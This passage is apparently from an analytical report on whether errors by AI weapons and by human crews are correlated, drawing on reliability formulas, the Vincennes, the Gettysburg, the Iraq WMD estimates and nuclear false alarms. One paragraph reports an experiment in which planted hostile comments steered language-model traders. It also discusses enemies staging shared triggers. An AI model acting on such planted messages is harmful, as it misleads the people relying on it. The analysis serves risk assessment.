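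An effective number of nine means that the 100 units provide as much information as nine independent units would. All 100 still carry live ammunition, so the lower number does not reduce the damage they can do.

The formula also assumes that the correlation is known and fixed, but units that react to one another can increase it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that a fleet of agents can have a shared risk that adding more agents does not remove, even if every agent runs a different model and suffers only independent shocks. This happens when agents respond to their peers and the strength of that response varies with the environment. For example, armed drones might all give more weight to their neighbours' alarms during a crisis. An assessor who measured their correlation on a quiet day would then underestimate it.

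### The same correlation can produce different disasters

Knowing the error rate and the correlation is not enough to calculate the chance that many units fail together. For example, suppose that ρ is 0.1 for the 100 units. This correlation could come from a rare shock that makes every unit err, as in the beta-factor model. It could also come from an error rate that varies between situations, very low in most and much higher in a few, as might happen if fog made all the cameras less reliable without blinding them.

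| Pattern of errors | At least one | Ten or more | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 8 in 100 million | Practically never |
| ρ = 0.1, rare shock hits every unit | 60% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ρ = 0.1, error rate varies | 21% | 2.9% | Practically never |
| Fully shared | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The two middle rows have the same average and the same correlation, but ten or more errors are about 29 times as likely in the second of them, and more likely there than when the error is fully shared. If a rival would respond to ten shots, partial sharing could therefore be the worst of the four cases. Because the average is one error per situation, no pattern can produce ten or more errors in more than 10% of situations.

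The calculation for the third row uses a standard curve, the beta distribution (no relation to the beta factor), to describe how the error rate varies. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which examines trading advice from language models, uses the same curve to find the result of a three-way vote. Restated for errors, with q as each unit's error rate, the chance that at least two of three are wrong is:

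q(q + ρ(1 − q))(3 − 2q + ρ(2q − 1)) ÷ (1 + ρ)

With q = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the vote fails in 0.29% of situations, more than twice the beta-factor result, although the correlation is almost the same. Under the same formula, correlation makes a vote worse when each unit is usually right, but slightly better when each is usually wrong. If each unit would misidentify some unfamiliar aircraft 60% of the time, the vote would be wrong about 65% of the time with three independent units and 60% with three identical ones.

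Engineers and bankers have had the same difficulty. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) compares several models of a system with 30 components, all set to the same beta factor for any pair of components. Under the most stressful settings, the average number of components lost in the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15 across the models. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) describes every pattern of joint loan defaults that fits a given average and correlation, and derives limits on the losses. Someone assessing weapons could also calculate such limits and report a best and a worst case, instead of picking one pattern for convenience.

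The NRC avoids some of this trouble in its own plant models by using the alpha factor model, a more detailed method with separate probabilities for two components failing together, three failing together, and so on. This method requires data on each kind of event. The handbook accepts the beta factor where such data are limited, as they surely are for most new weapons.

### Errors that come back

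The examples so far treat each error as random, but much software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Shorthill and colleagues describe a software failure as a hidden defect that certain operating conditions activate. On this view, an error rate of 1% means that one situation in a hundred contains the trigger, and the unit will err every time it meets that situation.

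Suppose low sun strikes the same window on ten evenings in a row. A unit that errs at random, 1% of the time, has about a 10% chance of making at least one false report over the ten evenings and almost no chance of making ten. A deterministic unit has a 99% chance of making none and a 1% chance of making one every evening. The average number of false reports is again the same, but the deterministic errors cluster in time as well as across units.

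This affects how an assessor should count opportunities for failure. Suppose a force of identical units meets 50 situations in a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a mass error. If the situations are very different, the chance of at least one mass error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If they are nearly the same, the chance is only about 1%, but any mass error will occur in all 50. The rival might see the first as an accident but is unlikely to see the tenth that way.

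It also means that running the same program again on the same data is no check, because a deterministic error will recur where a random lapse probably would not. Language models are a partial exception, because they often generate words with some randomness and may answer differently the second time. But if the model is very likely to make the error, most of the repeats will contain it. Engineers can reproduce a deterministic error, unlike a sentry's moment of inattention, and so find its cause and correct it in every copy.

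### Where the estimates go wrong

The main difficulty is that shared failures are too rare to measure. In the three-system example, all three err together once in a thousand situations, so a trial of several hundred might easily record none, and an assessor could wrongly conclude that β is zero. Nuclear regulators have analysed more than 900 events, dating back to 1969, that could have led towards a serious accident, yet the NRC still reports a lack of operating data for large groups of components. Armed forces are unlikely to have comparable records for a new AI system. For the three-way vote, a β of 0.01 gives a failure chance of 0.04% and a β of 0.5 gives 0.51%. If the evidence cannot rule out either value, the assessor should report the whole range.

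Assessors can also put the wrong units in the group. The NRC handbook describes a 1998 failure at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, where electric pumps and steam-turbine pumps were supposed to back each other up. Both kinds failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. The handbook advises analysts to treat such cases as an uncertainty rather than model them explicitly, because the data are so thin. Assessors could easily make a similar mistake with language models from different makers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that the errors of such models may not be independent.

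Some published figures look like correlations but do not belong in these formulas, such as the 60% agreement on wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found and the equivalent 87% in the study of Colombian law. These figures measure how often models give the same wrong answer when both err, whereas ρ also depends on how often the models err on the same question. That can be rare even if the models give the same wrong answer every time it happens.

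Even a sound measurement applies only to the situations tested. Units that err independently on clear days may all fail in a dust storm, and testing mostly on clear days will miss this. Crises also tend to bring unusual movements and data, so the error rate may be higher when errors matter most.

The calculation becomes unreliable if an enemy can choose the trigger. Ross and colleagues filled a simulated market with language-model traders and gave them all the same eight comments. When the comments were neutral, every trade pushed the price towards its true value. When the comments all claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, only 42% to 68% of trades pushed the price towards its true value, depending on the model. The price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline when there were no other kinds of trader. The hostile comments also told the models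 to trade on the lower figure, so the test was closer to a false order than to a subtle deception. It still shows that a planted message can make agreement between models harmful, even if that agreement is normally useful.

If an enemy finds the shared trigger and can stage it, the chance of a mass error among the 100 units on the border rises from 1% to nearly 100%. If each unit had a different flaw, the enemy would need to find and stage a hundred triggers, and if the errors were random, there would be no trigger to find. These formulas can estimate only the chance of a shared error in ordinary use, so an assessor should report the chance of a deliberate trigger separately.

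## Checking whether human mistakes are independent

Scharre's argument assumes that people rarely make the same mistake at the same time. To check this, an assessor has to test the people as well as the machines.

### What makes people differ

Two people who look at the same radar track may judge it differently because of their experience, how closely they are paying attention, what they have heard beforehand, or their temperament. Armed forces reduce each of these differences, sometimes deliberately:

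| Source of difference | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Experience | The same course and the same simulated attacks for everyone |
| Attention | A long night watch or a gun battle that tires or distracts the whole crew |
| Information | One display, one voice circuit, one intelligence briefing |
| Temperament | Selection for the job, standing orders, a superior whom nobody likes to contradict |

Judges face few of these pressures, so their decisions give some idea of how much trained people vary when they decide alone. In an experiment reported in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Eldridge and Partridge, 1974), American federal judges sentenced the same cases. They disagreed substantially about whether to send someone to prison and for how long.

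Judges also disagree with themselves. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared pairs of similar cases. Most judges made the same decision in 60–80% of the pairs they had decided themselves, while two different judges agreed only slightly more often than chance. A judge who departed at random from their usual ruling in 18% of cases would decide both cases the same way in about 70% of pairs. The 18% figure probably overstates the inconsistency, because the paired cases were not identical and some of the different decisions may have been justified.

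Wide disagreement does not prove that errors are independent, since judges could choose sentences that differ by years and still all be too harsh. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) describe an experiment in which 31 federal judges decided a simulated war-crimes appeal. Sympathy for the defendant, though legally irrelevant, influenced the judges but not law students or OpenAI's GPT-4o, which followed precedent. The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reports that other leading language models behaved like GPT-4o. In a different experiment, however, neither the judges nor GPT favoured the more sympathetic party. A bias that professionals share on one task may be absent on another, so an assessor should test people on the task that the machine would take over.

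### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that all 290 people aboard died. The ship's Aegis system, a network of radar and computers that tracks targets, recorded the airliner's path accurately. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares those recordings with what the crew believed.

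1. An operator checked the aircraft's identification signal. For almost 90 seconds his equipment stayed pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew away from it, and he picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14 over the ship's voice circuit.
2. The petty officer who relayed information about air contacts accepted this. When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, he began to report that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing.
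3. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the display in front of him. He said later that he had "no reason to doubt" his colleagues.
4. The captain, who was concentrating on the gunboats, decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The airliner was at almost 13,000 feet and still climbing.

Three others in the room also believed that the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the inquiry as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that it was "not clear that they had arrived at that conclusion independently". Whether they did greatly affects how likely they were to all be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four people misreads an altitude 1% of the time. All four will be wrong once in 100 million readings if they err independently, but once in a hundred if three of them repeat whatever the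 first one says.

Navy doctors thought the petty officer might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, an error they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer read out the decreasing distance to the aircraft and others took it for altitude. Either way, the crew had reasons to make the same mistake, because they had heard the same announcement of an F-14 and their commanders had warned them to expect an attack over the holiday weekend.

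Some people did judge the aircraft differently. An officer on the Vincennes said that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, two men recalled identifying it as a civilian flight and reporting this to an officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides recalled judging the aircraft harmless, partly because its path would not bring it close to his ship. These are recollections from after the event, when everyone knew what the aircraft was, so they may overstate how clearly anyone recognised it at the time.

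Several members of the Vincennes crew made the same memory error. They remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet before or as the ship launched its missiles, and the ship's report gave that height. According to the recordings, the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. An assessor who had only the crew's testimony would have found several witnesses agreeing on the wrong altitude.

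The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true height. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. An automatic Aegis might still have fired on the airliner, since the system could not identify aircraft types and the crew had already labelled this one "unknown, assumed enemy".

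A superior's approval added little protection. The regional task force commander agreed to the engagement after telling the Vincennes to warn the aircraft first, but he had no live data of his own and relied on the ship's reports.

### The intelligence failure over Iraq

Unlike the Vincennes crew, who had a few minutes and shared one room, American intelligence agencies had worked for years in separate buildings when they made a shared error in October 2002. They jointly estimated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry, traces how so many analysts went wrong.

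An earlier mistake in the opposite direction was part of the cause. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been far more advanced than they had thought, and they became determined not to miss hidden weapons again. The commission thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had some, but found that this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Some analysts then treated evidence against it as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well.

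Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes shows how this worked. Most of the agencies concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, and with that reasoning almost nothing Iraq could have said about the tubes would have changed their minds.

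The agencies also shared sources. Nearly all their information on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The President's daily intelligence briefings made this worse, because repeated reports looked like new confirmation even when they all came from the same source. An assessor should count the sources behind such reports, since repeating one witness's claims doesn't make them more reliable.

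Other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had such weapons, and defenders of the American agencies cited this as an excuse. The services may have agreed because they shared assumptions or sources, or because the question was hard. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop work and destroy weapons. Agreement on a wrong answer does not reveal its cause, and the same problem arises in the dispute over whether language models share flaws or merely face the same difficult questions. The commission found enough serious weaknesses in the evidence to conclude that the agencies should have been less certain, however hard the question was.

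### The Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18 jets within about a minute as they returned to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The cruiser's first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Gettysburg targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The Navy published its investigation a year later with many passages blacked out, so the public account is incomplete.

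Several pieces of equipment were faulty or out of use. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the following from the investigation and a Navy briefing:

- The system that identifies friendly aircraft had failed intermittently during the deployment.
- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been losing its connection. Air Force Times reports that it was down for about three hours on the evening before the shooting.
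- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in the identification system existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. Many ships therefore shared a software flaw of the kind that worries Scharre.

The crew's errors were partly separate from these faults. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning and did not know that the identification system was malfunctioning. Air Force Times adds that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, which gave them a reason to think the two that appeared were something else. Investigators found that several other pieces of information should have shown that the jets were friendly.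 They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, 2025).

The investigators concluded that people elsewhere in the strike group also had enough information and time to stop the shooting but did not speak up forcefully. One of the pilots called over the radio for the ship to stop shooting, and for almost five minutes the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire. The crews had little practice together. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that sailors and officers at several levels had relied too heavily on information from the ship's technology.

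The machine fault and the human errors reinforced each other. A working identification system would probably have corrected the crew's belief that all the jets had landed, and a crew that knew about the fault would have had reason to look for other evidence. An assessor who estimated the two failure rates separately and multiplied them would have greatly underestimated the chance of both failures happening together.

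The second shot also weakens the point in Scharre's report that a person who approves each action can usually prevent a failure from happening twice. People made the decisions on the Gettysburg, but the crew fired at a second jet before anyone had corrected the mistake about the first.

### How far people and machines differ

**Variation between individuals.** People differ more than copies of one program do, but their errors can still be correlated. If the errors of a hundred people correlated at 0.1 to 0.3, the range that Spiro cites for human forecasters, they would be equivalent to between about three and nine independent people under the formula for effective numbers. A hundred language models as similar as the three that Spiro tested would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent models, and a hundred identical programs with the same input would be equivalent to one. The human range comes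 from forecasters rather than gun crews, and Spiro's measure exaggerates correlation, so the order of these results is more reliable than the figures.

**Variation on repeating the task.** People also vary when they repeat a task, as the judges did, so a second look may correct a momentary lapse, whereas a deterministic program would repeat its error. A second look helps much less when the error comes from a false belief, as on the Gettysburg, where the same crew repeated its mistake within a minute.

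**Noticing that a situation makes no sense.** People can draw on knowledge that nobody thought to give a machine, as Petrov did when he doubted the Soviet warning in 1983. An officer on the Vincennes similarly suggested that the aircraft was a commercial flight, but his colleagues had already settled on an F-14. People can also mistake a warning sign for confirmation of what they expect, as happened with the aluminium tubes. Machines struggle with the unexpected too. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who argues that battlefields will always vary more than the data used to build autonomous systems. Some programs do notice problems, though, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the faulty test in Vaid's experiments. If one copy of a program reliably recognises an anomaly, the others should too, so copying can spread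 good judgement as well as bad.

**Speed of spread.** On the Vincennes, a false identification spread across one room in seconds. The errors about Iraq spread through reports and briefings over years. CrowdStrike's faulty file, by contrast, reached millions of computers in little more than an hour. People can also be slow to correct errors. The WMD Commission found that a report from a fabricator was still in circulation almost a year after officials had discredited him.

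An assessor can measure the first three differences directly by giving the same recorded situations to several crews in separate rooms and bringing the crews back later to repeat some of them. A few of the situations should include displayed information that contradicts itself. The assessor can then plant one false report, let the crews talk to one another, and measure how many people adopt it and how fast. The assessor should also run the same tests on the program. Crews who know they are in a trial may be more alert than usual, so they will probably perform better than they would on duty.

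On this evidence, human and machine mistakes differ in independence only by degree. The difference is smallest inside a single operations room, where everyone already depends on the same displays and voice circuit. It grows as one program replaces people at more separate posts, each with their own view of events, and is largest when the program can act at all of them before anyone compares what the posts have seen. Replacing the Vincennes's air-defence team with a program might have reduced independence only a little. Putting the same program on the Sides as well could have removed the people who judged the airliner differently.

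## What false nuclear alarms show about separate checks

In both the Vincennes and Iraqi weapons cases, several people agreed on a wrong answer, largely because they relied on the same reports. The designers of nuclear warning systems took more care to keep their checks separate. False alarms in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 tested those checks.

### Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor

The American warning system of 1980 detected missiles through two physical effects. Satellites detected the heat of a burning missile motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this "dual phenomenology" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* and describe it as a critical feature of the design.

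The rule protects against common-cause failure because few innocent events produce both the heat of a rocket motor and a radar echo moving along a missile's path. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket motor to a heat sensor, but it gives no such echo. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported an attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), but the moon does not look like a burning motor to a heat sensor. A second radar of the same type would have been a weaker check, since it might well have made the same error.

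A single sensor can also give a false alarm with high confidence. William Odom, a military aide in the White House, got a call at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. He told his superior that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

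But waiting for a second sensor takes time. An intercontinental missile needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and radars would detect it several minutes after satellites did. A missile from a submarine could arrive much sooner. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom found the October call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

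The two signals also have to stay separate until they reach the people who compare them. Suppose satellites and radars err independently and both give a false alarm on the same night only once in 10,000 nights. If both signals pass through one computer that falsely shows both sensors detecting an attack on one night in 1,000, false alarms that appear to come from both sensors become eleven times as common. Perfect sensors would remove only one-eleventh of these false alarms.

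In 1980, a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, analysed sensor data and sent the results to three other command posts. These were at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, in the Pentagon, and at a reserve site in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radars also sent their data directly to all three posts, so the officers there could check NORAD's results against it.

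### A convincing attack that no sensor had seen

On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to a later posting by the National Security Archive. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the display looked like a full attack on command posts, bombers and land-based missiles. It also appeared at several command posts, so it did not look like a local fault. An officer who asked those other posts what they could see would have heard the same false report.

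The attack was a test scenario that had entered NORAD's live warning display. Nobody ever established how it got there, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Officers caught the error by checking data that came directly from the sensors. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the events in a memorandum to President Carter, which Odom (1979) sent up for approval in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected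 nothing. Brown wrote that the commands had established within six minutes that the alarm was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment.

By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces were put on higher alert. Kimball (2019), in *Arms Control Today*, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, whereas Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for them. Brown was closer to the events but was also defending the system. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* records that a White House official called Brown's explanation "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball".

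### A chip that turned zeros into twos

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack, but within two minutes they sent bomber crews to start their aircraft's engines, as their instructions required on any indication of attack. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, lists counts of 2, 200 and 2,020 missiles at Strategic Air Command. At one point the Pentagon's display showed that 220 missiles had already landed.

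NORAD constantly sent the other posts a filler message to show that the lines were open. It had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Investigators concluded that a faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. The chip was in a device that transmitted NORAD's results. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so it stayed clear, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending.

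Brown (1980) reported in *False Missile Alerts* that officers recognised the alarm as false within two to three minutes. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not make sense as an attack, and different posts were seeing different things. Only the first would have helped much in November 1979, when the false attack was coherent and appeared at several posts. A language model that writes situation reports would probably make errors like the one in 1979, because its mistakes tend to read as smoothly as its correct answers.

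On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. A program that engineers had installed to catch the error did not stop it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

### Petrov and the missing second sensor

The alarm that Petrov handled on 26 September 1983 began when sunlight triggered the Soviet satellites' sensors. The system reported one missile and then four more. According to Physics Today, Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because he expected the United States to open a war with a barrage, not five missiles. His other reasons were that he distrusted the new satellites and that the ground radars showed nothing.

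At first, the lack of radar detections was weak evidence that the alarm was false. The radars could detect a missile only minutes after the satellites had detected its launch, so they would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. Petrov therefore had to rely on his own reasoning for longer than the American officers, whose sensors contradicted the alarm almost at once.

Many other officers would probably have doubted the alarm as Petrov did, but no one has shown the same display to enough officers to estimate how many. Petrov's training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles, and other officers with that training would have had the same main reason for doubt. The American officers, at several posts, also reached the right conclusion quickly, though with better evidence. However, *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a time of high tension,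 when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. An officer who was expecting war might have taken five missiles for the first of many, much as the Vincennes crew mistook an airliner for the attack they expected.

If Petrov had passed the alert on as genuine, Soviet doctrine very probably would not have triggered immediate retaliation, contrary to some popular accounts, such as bad.technology's *The Petrov Incident*. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the report: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. At most, the General Staff and political leaders would have issued a preliminary command, and no missiles would have left unless sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

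Three more levels of command would all have relied on the same satellite report, so they would not have added three independent checks. The radars and explosion sensors would have provided the independent evidence. Petrov's judgement was still valuable because it kept a false warning from reaching frightened leaders as a real one.

### A real rocket

On 25 January 1995 Russian radars detected a large research rocket launched from Norway. On radar it looked like the opening of an American nuclear attack, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), and President Boris Yeltsin said that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system in response. If the rocket had been a missile from a submarine, he would have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

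The equipment had not malfunctioned. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The Russians stood down after tracking the rocket long enough to see that it was not heading for their territory.

A second kind of sensor would not have exposed this mistake. A research rocket has a hot motor and a solid body, so a satellite with a view of the launch would have confirmed the radar report. Sensors can detect a rocket and show where it is going, but someone still has to work out why it was launched, and the useful separate check on that was the notice from Norway.

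### Did a person save the day?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data. Brown likewise put his trust in human safeguards and told Carter there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action. The four alarms give people different amounts of credit:

| Alarm | Where the error arose | Did another kind of sensor contradict it? | What people contributed |
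|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | NORAD's computer system | Yes, within about a minute | Compared the displays |
| June 1980 | The device that sent out NORAD's results | Yes, from the start | Compared the displays and noticed that the numbers made no sense |
| September 1983 | The satellites | Only after some minutes | Judged the alarm false before the radars could settle it |
| January 1995 | The reading of a real launch | No | Followed the rocket's path |

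In the American cases, people did the comparing, but they could do so only because the direct lines gave them something to compare. A story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, quoted by the National Security Archive, shows how much this mattered. Odom telephoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning, waking him to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. He then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

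The Archive dates the call to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. June is more plausible because of the hour and because 2,200 contains only twos and zeros. Gates was retelling another man's memory, so the details are uncertain. But in Gates's version, the senior official accepted the alarm, then changed his mind because of the separate sensors.

People following procedure also made the June alarm more visible. The Pentagon's duty officer, already convinced that the data were false, called a conference of senior commanders to close the matter. Under the rules, such a conference triggered other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

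Petrov's case is the best evidence for human judgement, but it does not show that a machine could never have done the job. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, point out that a rule-based system can follow only its rules and often does badly in new situations. A programmer could have written Petrov's main reason, that five missiles were too few, as a simple rule. It would have been harder to make the satellite system allow for its own unreliability. That required someone or something outside the system that could take into account how new and unproven it was.

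Keeping a person in charge of the launch decision, as the American and Chinese presidents agreed to do in 2024, does not by itself provide such an outside view. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI errors could spread through connected systems and shape what leaders believe before they decide. An assessor should therefore ask what information would reach that person without passing through the suspect machine, and whether it would arrive in time.

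Officers who repeatedly dismiss false alarms may come to dismiss a real one. Brown was determined to prevent this, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. An adversary able to plant false alarms could try to teach officers to ignore warnings.

### What survived alarms can prove

Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war and note that states have spent vast resources on preventing one. Good safeguards may therefore explain the record, but we cannot tell from the numbers alone. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, four American alarms went as far as a threat assessment conference, the stage just below the one that includes the president. If each had carried a 50% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war all four times would still have been one in 16.

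Counting lesser alarms does not help much. Officers held 147 conferences over possible threats in those 18 months. If each had carried the same independent chance of war, the fact that none led to war would rule out only chances above about 2% per conference, at 95% confidence. At 98 conferences a year, a 2% chance would mean about two wars a year. Nobody thinks the danger was that great, but that judgment comes from knowing how the system worked rather than from the count. A longer record would give a lower limit, but only by combining data from machines and procedures that changed over the years.

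The record is also biased and incomplete. If one of these alarms had led to an all-out nuclear war, the archives might have been destroyed and few historians might have survived. Anyone studying the record would therefore find mostly harmless alarms whether the risk had been high or low. NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own equipment before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate that there were two or three a year. When the US government released the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) in January 2025, it still withheld the new warning procedures.

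The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that the good outcomes show the system was safe. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the same false alarms could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. A false alarm during a missile test was quite possible. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes a night in mid-March when real Soviet test missiles seemed for a few minutes to threaten Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night instead of eleven weeks later, the officers could not have said that the sensors showed nothing. They would have had to notice that the numbers and paths did not match, which takes longer.

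False alarms that ended safely are more useful for disproving claims of safety. In November 1979 Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) reports that in March 1980, during a test at a radar site not yet in service, the system mistook a simulated target for a real one. The incident was minor but involved the same kind of confusion. The Air Force later moved its testing to a separate centre that cost $16 million, and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) judged that this type of alarm should not recur. In 1985 GAO found that false events of some kind were still occurring.

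An assessor can learn more from these cases by imagining each safeguard removed in turn and asking what would have been left. Without the direct sensor lines in November 1979, the officers would have seen a coherent attack on several screens and had perhaps a few minutes to find another reason to doubt it. Without those lines in June 1980, officers would still have had the nonsensical numbers and the mismatch between posts. If a new warning system sends every sensor's data through one program, the assessor should treat the November case without its direct lines as the relevant precedent.

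## What weapon and intelligence errors since 2003 show

In the American nuclear alarms, officers could check a suspect display against direct lines from the sensors. An air-defence crew has fewer sources to compare and may have only a minute to compare them. A commander who reads an intelligence report may never see the evidence behind it. For each weapon or intelligence error, an assessor should ask whether it could have affected many units at once, how much time people had to react, whether it affected a rival state, and who stopped it.

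### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot air-defence system fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries clashed with friendly aircraft three times in less than two weeks. Brookings and Ding, in *Machine Failing*, give these details:

1. On 22 or 23 March (the accounts differ), a battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew thought it was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both people aboard the jet died.
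2. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot responded by destroying the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt.
3. About a week after that, a Patriot computer took an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved, and the pilot died.

Ding counts these incidents as a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, although in one of them the F-16 fired on the battery.

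The two fatal errors had different technical causes. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a ghost track, which is a false track of a ballistic missile. This happened to the F/A-18. In that case, a second radar of the same kind helped to cause the error instead of providing a check on the first.

In the Tornado's case, the Patriot mistook a real aircraft for an anti-radiation missile; there was no ghost track. Testers had already found this flaw, but nobody had corrected it or covered it in the crews' training. Two safeguards also failed. Either the jet did not send the signal identifying it as friendly, or the battery did not register it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and lacked a full picture of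 the airspace.

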